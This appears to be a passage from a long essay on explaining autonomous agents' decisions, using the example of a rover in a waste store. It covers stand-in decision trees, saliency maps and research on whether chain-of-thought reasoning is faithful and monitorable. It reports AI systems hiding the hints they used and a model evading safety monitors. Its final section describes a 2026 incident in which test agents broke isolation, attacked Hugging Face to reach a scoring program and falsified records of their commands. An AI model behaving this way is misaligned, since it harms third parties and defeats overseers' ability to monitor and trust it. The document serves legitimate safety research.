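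RIETO can also contradict the plan, which a program that only repeated the planner's reasoning could not do. If a user asks why the cutting speed isn't 800, RIETO sorts the relevant rules into those that support the plan, those that support the user's figure and those that allow both. If every argument supports the user's figure, RIETO reports that the user's figure is better.

Kühn and Birk ask whether such explanations deceive the user. They concede that developers need a real trace to verify how the program works, but argue that an end user mainly wants to know whether the plan is good. They imagine three plans: the best possible one, the one the planner produced and the one the explainer can justify most convincingly. They argue that the user should care how close each of the last two is to the best plan, rather than how close they are to each other. They also expect the explainer's plan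 to be better than the planner's, because the explainer can apply all the relevant rules to a single setting, while the planner has to ignore some in order to finish. They present this as a reasonable assumption and do not test it.

The argument works for a lathe plan, because an engineer can judge the whole plan on its merits before anyone cuts metal. It works badly for the rover's operator, who needs to know what the rover will do next. When a radiation reading made the rover turn near a harmless pallet, a program like RIETO could find the rule about obstacles, confirm that there was an obstacle and present the rule as the reason. The obstacle may have been a good reason to turn, but the rover turned because of the radiation reading.

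Barzilay and colleagues object to REX for a more practical reason. An explainer that has to find its own path to the conclusion repeats much of the expert system's work. They kept the separate vocabulary but had the expert system record statements in it while reasoning. In their example, a program that recommends security measures for computer systems uses a relation between a defence, its location, the damage it prevents, the places where it prevents that damage and the kinds of damage that would disable it. The explanation needs only the statement that the defence prevents the damage, so the program records that simpler statement. The resulting explanation stays tied to the actual reasoning and uses terms that people use, but this works only if the system's reasoning already contains something that translates into those terms.

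### Narrators for learned systems

An engineer could connect a VISTA-style explainer to a rover steered by a trained network and give the explainer the sensor readings, the rover's movements and everything known about waste stores. The trace would contain no goals, because the network stores none that anyone can read. The design rationale would be nearly empty. The engineers could write down what they rewarded during training, such as reaching waypoints without collisions, but the network may have learned something else. For example, if the pallets in training usually cast shadows, it may have learned to avoid dark patches on the floor. An explainer that used the engineers' notes would still report that the rover was avoiding a collision.

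One early response was to learn the explanations as well. In *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected people's explanations of their own moves as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. They then trained a neural network to translate a game state and a move into a similar explanation, and used it to generate rationales for a separate program that played the game.

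The network's sentences were based on the reasons people gave for their own moves. When the program jumped left, the network produced what a human player might have said after jumping left in that position, which may have had nothing to do with how the program chose the move. Ehsan and colleagues measured how people perceived the rationales, including whether they found them understandable, human-like and adequate to justify the move. These are measures of plausibility, so a rationale could score highly on all of them and still be false.

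Language models have made this kind of narration much easier because they don't need commentary collected specially for the task. Given the rover's log, a model can write a readable account of the afternoon and answer follow-up questions in ordinary English, without the clicks and templates that VISTA needed. It can also supply a reason for every action, because it has learned from a great deal of text why vehicles turn. In effect, it does what Wick described, connecting the observed events in a plausible way, but it has far more connections to draw on than REX had.

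Narrators of this kind can misreport what the rover did or invent reasons for it, and a log helps only with the first error. If the narrator writes that the rover took a reading at Waypoint A when it did not, a program can check the claim against the log. If the narrator writes that the rover turned to protect the drums, no log entry confirms or contradicts it. Giving the model a complete log therefore addresses only part of the problem that Wachowiak and colleagues raised, that a model without logs may make up its answers. The model can still invent reasons, and they may be more convincing because every fact around them is correct.

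In the 2025 driving tests of AXIS, five language models wrote explanations without the simulator. Explanations from four of them made the judge worse at guessing the car's goal than it was with no explanation, although most of these four slightly improved its predictions of the car's next action. Llama 3.3's explanations made it worse at both.

Newer models would probably misread fewer of those scenarios. But the researchers could score the explanations only because an expert had written down what the car was doing and why. Nobody can confidently write such a reference account for a learned policy, so it is hard to measure how often a narrator makes up reasons. One partial check would be to give the narrator the log of an agent that moves at random. Any purpose it reported would be made up, and how often it reported one would indicate how far to trust its explanations of behaviour that looks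 purposeful.

A narrator's reason is more useful when an engineer treats it as a guess to test by counterfactual replay. But replay is less help with a claim about purpose. Replaying the decision without the pallet can show that the turn depended on it, but the result may be the same whether the rover turns to protect the drums or to avoid anything dark.

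## Standing in for a learned policy with something readable

A narrator's reason for one turn is hard to check. A rule that predicts every turn is easier to check, because an engineer can run the rover and count how often the rule is right. Several methods therefore explain an unreadable neural network by building a stand-in model, a simple, readable model that imitates the network.

### Summarising a policy in a sentence

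Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, describe software that answers questions such as "When do you turn?" The software watches the controller run and records which action it took in each state. The method doesn't depend on how the controller selects actions, so Hayes and Shah could apply it to hand-written code, a table of learned values and a deep neural network.

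Programmers have to supply the vocabulary, a set of yes-or-no descriptions of a state, called predicates, each with a matching English phrase. For the rover, "obstacle ahead" might be true whenever the laser scanner detects something within two metres. The software collects the states in which the rover turned, then looks for the shortest logical expression that is true in all of them and false in the states where the rover did something else.

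Suppose there are three predicates, and the log covers seven of their eight combinations:

| Obstacle ahead | High radiation | Low battery | What the rover did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Turned |
| Yes | No | Yes | Turned |
| No | Yes | No | Turned |
| No | Yes | Yes | Turned |
| Yes | Yes | No | Turned |
| No | No | No | Drove on |
| No | No | Yes | Drove on |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Never observed |

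A full description of the turns would list five combinations of three predicates. The software shortens the list by merging combinations that differ in only one predicate. The top two rows, for example, differ only in the battery, so the software can drop the battery from both. If it also counts the unobserved combination as a turn, the list shrinks to "obstacle ahead or high radiation". Hayes and Shah shorten the list with a procedure engineers have used since the 1950s to simplify electronic circuits.

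The short answer is easy to understand, but it includes a prediction about a situation nobody has observed. The software selected that prediction because it made the sentence shorter.

The software can use the same records to answer why-not questions. If someone asks why the rover didn't take a reading, the software compares the current state with states in which the rover does take readings, and reports the predicates that differ. For example, it might report that the rover was not at a waypoint.

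The vocabulary also limits which explanations the software can give. If the network responds to dark ground and no programmer wrote a predicate for darkness, the software will describe the rover's turns as well as it can in terms of obstacles, radiation and batteries, and never mention darkness. If two states match on every predicate but the rover acted differently in them, no expression built from those predicates can describe the policy exactly.

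### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in an action. The rover's tree might first test whether the nearest object is closer than two metres, and then whether the radiation is above a limit. The software that fits the tree chooses both the tests and the limits. It tries many tests on a set of recorded states, keeps the one that best separates the different actions, and repeats this within each resulting group.

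The best-known way to fit such a tree to a learned policy is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They wanted to prove that a controller was safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. VIPER works as follows:

1. The network controls the system, and the software records each state with the network's choice.
2. The software fits a tree to these records.
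3. The tree controls the system. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would not have reached, and the software records what the network would have done in them.
4. The software adds the new records to the old ones and fits another tree, giving more weight to states in which a mistake would be costly.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 many times, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

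weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) among the available actions a

Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward if the system takes action a in state s and the network chooses every later action. V(s) is the expected total if the network also chooses the action in s. The weight is small in an empty corridor, where even the worst action loses little reward, and large next to a drum, where the worst action is a collision. In the video game Pong, this weighting reduced the tree needed for a perfect score from 7,967 nodes (tests or final actions) to 769.

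| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Atari tree used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image, so someone had to extract these numbers first.

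When Bastani and colleagues mathematically checked the tree for simplified Pong, they found that the paddle could swing back and forth near the edge of the screen and miss the ball. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top. The network did not miss the ball in that situation, so anyone who had used the tree to explain the network would have reported a fault the network didn't have.

Later researchers have extended the method to harder tasks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one successor that beat VIPER on both reward and similarity to the original policy. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to the policies of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching a grid for targets. Trees given only the drones' raw observations matched 78.2% of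 the networks' choices. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement to 97.9%.

Each of those trees contained about 1,800 tests. A single decision passes through at most 15 of them, so software can list the conditions behind one action, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's trees for this, arguing that a deep tree isn't interpretable if people cannot work through its computations themselves. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract trees of 8 to 15 nodes that cover the paths leading to likely collisions.

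Another option is to prune the tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) count how often a running policy reaches each node, remove the least-used nodes and run the smaller tree to see how much reward it loses. If it loses too much, they restore the nodes and remove fewer. On a simulated moon landing, they cut a tree from 1,024 final actions to 32, and its average score fell from 236.5 to 206.4, but scores varied widely between landings, and some trees of intermediate size did worse than the small one.

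Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the smaller trees. Their method accepts a smaller tree if the reward stays high enough, even if the tree no longer makes the same choices as the network. It may also remove the branches a teammate most needs, because surprising actions often happen in rare situations, which the least-used branches cover.

### Measuring how well the stand-in matches

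The usual measure of a match is fidelity, the share of situations in which the stand-in chooses the same action as the network. For a set D of situations that the system visited,

fidelity = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[T(s) = π(s)]

where |D| is the number of situations in the set, T(s) is the stand-in's choice in situation s, and π(s) is the network's choice. The term in square brackets counts as 1 when the choices are the same and 0 when they differ.

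Fidelity depends heavily on which situations are in the set. If the rover spends 95% of its time driving along clear corridors, the rule "always drive on" has 95% fidelity but predicts none of the turns, which are what the operator asks about.

A stand-in with high fidelity at each step can still have low fidelity over a whole journey. If disagreements are independent, the chance that the stand-in and the learned policy choose the same action at all n steps is the per-step fidelity raised to the power n. For 95% fidelity and 20 steps, this is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

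| Fidelity per step | Full agreement over 20 steps | Full agreement over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 97.9% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |

In practice, disagreements tend to cluster. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of them occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. Clustering makes full agreement over a journey more common than the table suggests. At 95% fidelity, a 20-step journey averages one disagreement, but if one journey in five contains five disagreements and the rest contain none, 80% of journeys match completely. The stand-in is least reliable on the remaining journeys, which are the difficult ones.

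Fidelity alone is weak evidence of safety. Farooq and Iqbal derive a worst-case limit on how far the network's probability of failure can exceed the tree's, which is the disagreement rate times the number of steps. For their drones this is 0.021 × 200 = 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. They ran the networks directly instead and found collisions in 0.2% of runs, compared with the 0.3% they had calculated for the trees. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, compared with a figure of 43.8% for the trees.

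Fidelity and performance can differ even more than this. Bastani and colleagues prove it with the example of a corridor, where the best policy goes left and exits at one particular point to collect the top reward. A policy that always goes left makes only one wrong choice but misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always goes right makes the wrong choice almost everywhere and earns nearly the top reward. Similar mismatches occur in experiments. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one stand-in for an Atari policy had a fidelity of 82.9% and played badly, while another had a fidelity of 54.7% and played better than the network it imitated.

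A good score therefore doesn't show that a stand-in explains the network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a tree that balanced a pole in all 50 test runs, which its network could also do. The network applied small, smooth forces, but the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed ones. An engineer trying to find out why the cart was shaking would learn nothing about the network from that tree.

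### Splitting the expected reward into named parts

Some methods make only part of the decision readable. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train a system to estimate each kind of future reward separately. The system still chooses the action with the highest total, but a person can see what makes up that total. Invented figures for the rover might look like this:

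| Expected reward | Drive to B | Drive to C | Advantage of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting waypoints | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Avoiding collisions | −8 | −1 | +7 |
| Avoiding radiation | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Saving energy | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last column already contains the answer to "Why C instead of B?" C's lower risk of collision outweighs all its disadvantages combined. With more kinds of reward, the list gets long, so Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

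These figures are faithful in one respect, because the system uses their sum to choose an action. But its designers have to separate the rewards before training, so they can't add this breakdown to a network that is already trained. The figures also don't show what led to each estimate. If the rover had learned to expect collisions on dark ground, the table would show that it turned to avoid a collision, but not that the dark ground made it expect one.

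### Showing the search tree of an agent that plans

A planning agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of several actions before it chooses one. The predictions form a search tree, with a branch for each possible action, which can serve as an explanation. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied whether people could find mistakes in such trees.

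Their agent played Tug of War, a strategy game they had designed. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes to attack the opponent's bases. Before each 30-second wave, the agent considered 20 of its own actions against 10 of the opponent's, and then 5 against 3 for the following wave. This gave up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 predicted positions. Learned components selected the actions to consider, predicted each new position and estimated the chance of winning from it. The agent split that chance among the different ways of winning, so a viewer could see, for instance, an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the opponent's top base.

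An interface initially showed only the line of play that the agent rated best for both sides, but users could open other branches. Three of the system's main developers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours together looking for flaws. They focused on 13 games the agent had lost and on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply.

The team found several predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one branch, a damaged base regained health, which cannot happen. In another, the opponent had soldiers of a type that none of its buildings could produce. The agent also continued to plan after a predicted defeat, and assigned some chance of winning to a position that could not exist. The team then wrote a script to look for more bases that regained health, and found this error shortly before the defeat in four of six lost games.

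Many of these errors didn't show in the agent's actions, so people watching it play would have missed them without the tree. But the five users had built the system, and no comparison group searched for flaws without the interface. Lam and colleagues also didn't show that the errors caused the defeats.

The search tree is more faithful than a tree fitted afterwards, since the agent used it to decide. Lam and colleagues could display it only because they had described each position in terms people understand, such as the number of soldiers in each part of a lane. Many planning agents instead search through learned internal states, and a person could not read a tree of those. Even when the tree is readable, the learned components are not, so a user can see that a prediction is impossible but not why the agent made it.

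### Maps of which inputs mattered

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, while others blur a patch or hide an object and measure the effect. A third kind uses attention weights, which Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found unreliable for their driving network.

Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps that the maps alone don't support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about the behaviour of learned agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further evidence.

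Atrey and colleagues tested one popular explanation using Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the bricks at the top. A saliency map of a trained agent was bright around a tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They then mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle.

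The agent may have learned something about tunnels in one place only, or the brightness may have had another cause. The mirrored image doesn't show which, but it rules out the general explanation that the saliency map seemed to support. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest ideas that other experiments can test.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend at all on what a network has learned. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned values with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains the trained network should change when this happens. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps for the randomized networks as for the intact ones. Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test.

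In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as it would for a network that had learned to recognise digits. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a network. A map that highlights the edges of the right object can look convincing even when it contains no information about the network.

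*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the original test depend on the images used. When a picture contains one object, almost any map will highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify one or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed this test by highlighting the object the network was trained to identify. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. Both studies used image classifiers, and neither shows how well the maps work for systems that act over time.

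Even an accurate map shows only where the input affected a decision, not why. If the rover's map is bright where a pallet stands, the bright area covers both the pallet and its shadow, so the map doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the reason

Suppose every obstacle in the rover's log cast a shadow, and the floor was bright everywhere else. The rules "avoid obstacles" and "avoid dark ground" would then both fit the log with 100% fidelity. Both are one predicate long, so preferring the shorter rule doesn't help, and neither would more entries of the same kind. Software that fits a decision tree might choose between them at random or by the order of the columns in the data.

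The engineer needs situations in which one feature is present without the other. She could lay a dark mat on an empty floor, or light a pallet from several sides so it casts no shadow.

| Rule | Dark mat, no obstacle | Obstacle, no shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Drives on | Turns |
| Avoid dark ground | Turns | Drives on |
| Avoid either | Turns | Turns |
| Avoid only the two together | Drives on | Drives on |

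All four rules fit the original log, and the engineer needs both tests to tell them apart. She can run the tests in the store or by counterfactual replay, but she has to think of shadows first.

The number of policies that fit a log grows quickly with the number of situations missing from it. Ten yes-or-no predicates give 1,024 combinations. If the log covers 1,000 of them and the rover can either turn or drive on, either action is possible in each of the other 24, so 2^24, or nearly 17 million, policies fit the log perfectly.

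A power-grid experiment shows that a stand-in can make similar choices from different information. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid by switching connections, then fitted a decision tree with 100 final actions to it. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. By shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring the effect, the researchers found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the grid was connected.

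An operator who read the tree would conclude that the network switches connections because of the grid's layout, but the load on the lines mattered more. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that this way of ranking inputs is less reliable when inputs vary together, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. They also point out that the tree's rules could fail if the same layout occurred under different electrical conditions.

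### Using a readable model from the start

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that people should not use unreadable models for important decisions. An explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace the network. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the person relying on it may not know which.

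Rudin also argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, a careful designer can often find a readable model that is as accurate as an unreadable one. This contradicts the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences. It predicted whether people would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program with secret workings that is used in American courts.

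One reply is that this works less well for robots, which often have to act on camera images or control many joints at once. In Ringer and Tokic's tests, trees matched their networks on simple tasks, but the score fell from 8,898 to 5,023 for a simulated cheetah and from 3,917 to 1,815 for a two-legged walker. They limited the trees to 1,024 final actions. Larger trees might have done better but would have been harder to read. For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. A person can see the comparison but may still not know why two parts counted as similar.

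Readable policies can also be hard to train directly. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that learns a decision tree without a network to imitate, and after 200,000 practice runs the tree scored only 104.3 out of 200 at balancing a pole. VIPER's tree, which learned by imitating a network, scored the full 200.

As a compromise, that result suggests training a network, fitting a tree to it and then putting the tree in control. The tree's explanations are then faithful even if the network's decisions had a different basis, because the tree makes the decisions. Dmitruka and Freivalds' tree kept the simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. They suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes chose at random between good and bad actions, while the tree always took the same action in the same situation. They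 would still add separate safety checks, since the tree briefly overloaded a line in one trial.

When such a tree performs well enough and is small enough to read, Rudin's argument is hard to rebut. The rover's choice between waypoints could well be such a case, with a network still interpreting the camera images. But a teammate usually has no say in how a system was built, and no one has found a small tree that can do what a language model does.

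## What a language model's written reasoning and inner activity reveal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so they seem to need no stand-in. If a language model chose the rover's route, it might write that a pallet blocks the way to B and that C is the nearest free waypoint, and then send the command to drive. The operator could read the answer to her question on a screen.

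Many researchers treat a language model's written reasoning, also called a chain of thought (CoT), as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used CoT also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did.

### Why the text is both working and report

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs its input once through a fixed number of layers, which researchers call a forward pass. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps the model can carry out in one pass, so it has to spread a longer problem over several passes. In an ordinary language model, a finished result can return to the first layer only as text the model has written. The text is therefore part of the computation, like the carried digits in a long addition on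 paper.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. If an answer stays the same when half the reasoning is removed, the model did not need that half to reach it.

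The text is an unreliable report of how the model decided, because every forward pass also does computation that isn't written down. The rover's model might settle on C in one pass because its instructions mention C three times, then write two sentences about the pallet, and nothing in the text would reveal this. Training doesn't prevent this, since developers mostly reward a model for good answers, and it can reach one without describing how.

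### Planting a hint and looking for it in the text

Researchers can show that a model's written reasoning omits a reason for its answer by planting that reason in the prompt themselves. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and wrote reasoning that supported A without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the questions being compared differ only in the biasing feature, so if that feature changes the answers but never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answers.

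Those models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, had no special training in reasoning at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested two models that had. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and another was code that appeared to grade the answers. In the cases where the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

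Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a hint led to an easy reward. The models learned to use the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. For a human teammate this may be the more worrying result, because developers train agents by rewarding success.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these, the hint influenced the answer.

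| What Young measured | Share of cases that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model (Seed-1.6-Flash) | 39.7% |
| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) | 89.9% |
| Hints that relied on consistency with an earlier answer | 35.5% |
| Hints that gave someone else's opinion | 53.9% |
| Reasoning text, all models, by keyword search | about 87.5% |
| Final answer, all models, by keyword search | about 28.6% |

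The last two rows matter most to someone working beside an agent, because a person who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements of the hint. Young concludes that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences.

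The percentages depend on how researchers count and on the type of hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's score on one test is therefore a poor guide to how complete its written reasoning will be on another kind of decision.

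*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since the factors it does mention may also have affected the answer. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but it doesn't help the rover's operator much if the omitted factor would have been enough on its own to send the rover to C.

The test may also yield less evidence about newer models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which reports that Claude Opus 4 used hints much less often than earlier models, so the researchers had few cases to study. The post argues that such tests are still useful.

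### When a task is too hard to do without writing

All these hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing about them, since it can take in "the answer is A" in one forward pass. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that people mostly want to detect complicated behaviour, such as planning sabotage, and that a model probably has to reason in writing to carry it out.

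To test this, METR made hints that took some work to understand. In one, an email posed a puzzle about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, and a reply mentioned that adding 4 to the solution gives the answer to the real question. The model had to work out 3 + 8 = 11 and then 11 + 4 = 15. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers collected hard mathematics questions with whole-number answers, so that a model could not guess them, and kept those that the model got wrong ten times out of ten.
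2. They wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty and measured how often a model could decipher each one without writing any reasoning.
3. They added a hint to a question and prompted the model to use it. A right answer then almost certainly came from the hint.
4. A second model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint or showed the main steps from the hint to the answer.

METR counted reasoning as faithful, in a relaxed sense, if it met either of these conditions. Suppose the hint is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gives 23. Its story about the dream is false, but a reader can follow the calculation. In 21,272 runs where the model could not decipher the hint without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly met neither condition.

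This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that models acknowledged hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. The hints were equally easy to use in both sets. If a model doesn't need to write in order to use a factor, it can leave that factor unmentioned even when the task is hard.

METR also gave o3 the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the hint, and asked it to judge whether the model had used one. o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the hint was easy and the reasoning never mentioned it, presumably because reasoning that makes no progress and then arrives at the right number looks suspicious.

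A false-alarm rate of 3.8% is low for an experiment but high for daily use. If one run in a hundred involved the behaviour, 10,000 runs would produce about 99 correct alarms and 376 false ones, so only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct. METR's tests also covered only mathematics and relied on an unnatural prompt to make the models use the hints at all.

A later post on the forum LessWrong, *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, reports similar results for newer models. Every model followed some easy hints without disclosing them, but the effect ranged from 3 percentage points above the rate without a hint to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The models' use of complex hints fell almost to that baseline.

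This suggests that the rover's written reasoning would show most of a long plan, such as a route through six waypoints that saves enough battery for the return. It would be a weaker guide to a single turn, which a capable model could choose in one pass.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

Monitorability is how well someone can detect a particular kind of behaviour by reading a model's reasoning and actions. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. The dream in METR's example is a false account of where the numbers came from, but anyone reading it could tell that something was wrong.

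In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called reading a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it escaped detection by OpenAI's monitors. The model's documentation calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026).

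These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This inference fits METR's argument. But a more capable model can do more in a single pass, so the range of such tasks is likely to grow.

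Looped Transformers run some of their layers repeatedly before writing the next token, which lets them carry out more steps in sequence without writing any of them down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's use of this design. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

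### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The largest public attempt to work out agents' reasons from their written reasoning followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into that way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a shared place to leave messages. About 1,200 of them used it, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

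Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes two main records. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

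The investigators linked the two records by identifying which agent wrote each message and which agents read it. To see how much was missing, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, but that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it because many had gaps.

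Three people could not read all this in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. To study motives, the analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour and tagged each one with every reason that appeared in its reasoning.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
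|---|---|
| To get at the program that scored the exercises, or information about it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To get their target program reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis agents chose one main motive for each agent, which was the scoring program for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR cautions that the investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and that the two leading motives were often hard to separate.

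The reasoning text changed the interpretation of some actions. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of what they had done. An investigator who saw only the actions would probably have concluded that the agents wanted to hide the attack from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about this always concerned the automatic scorer. They had read that it would check how they got the flag, and they expected it to fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the agents were acting on a false belief, which a list of their commands would not have revealed.

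The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning text, which is some evidence that it was not written for an audience. But in about 7% of the transcripts, they had made some commands in the tool records differ from those that actually ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to notice.

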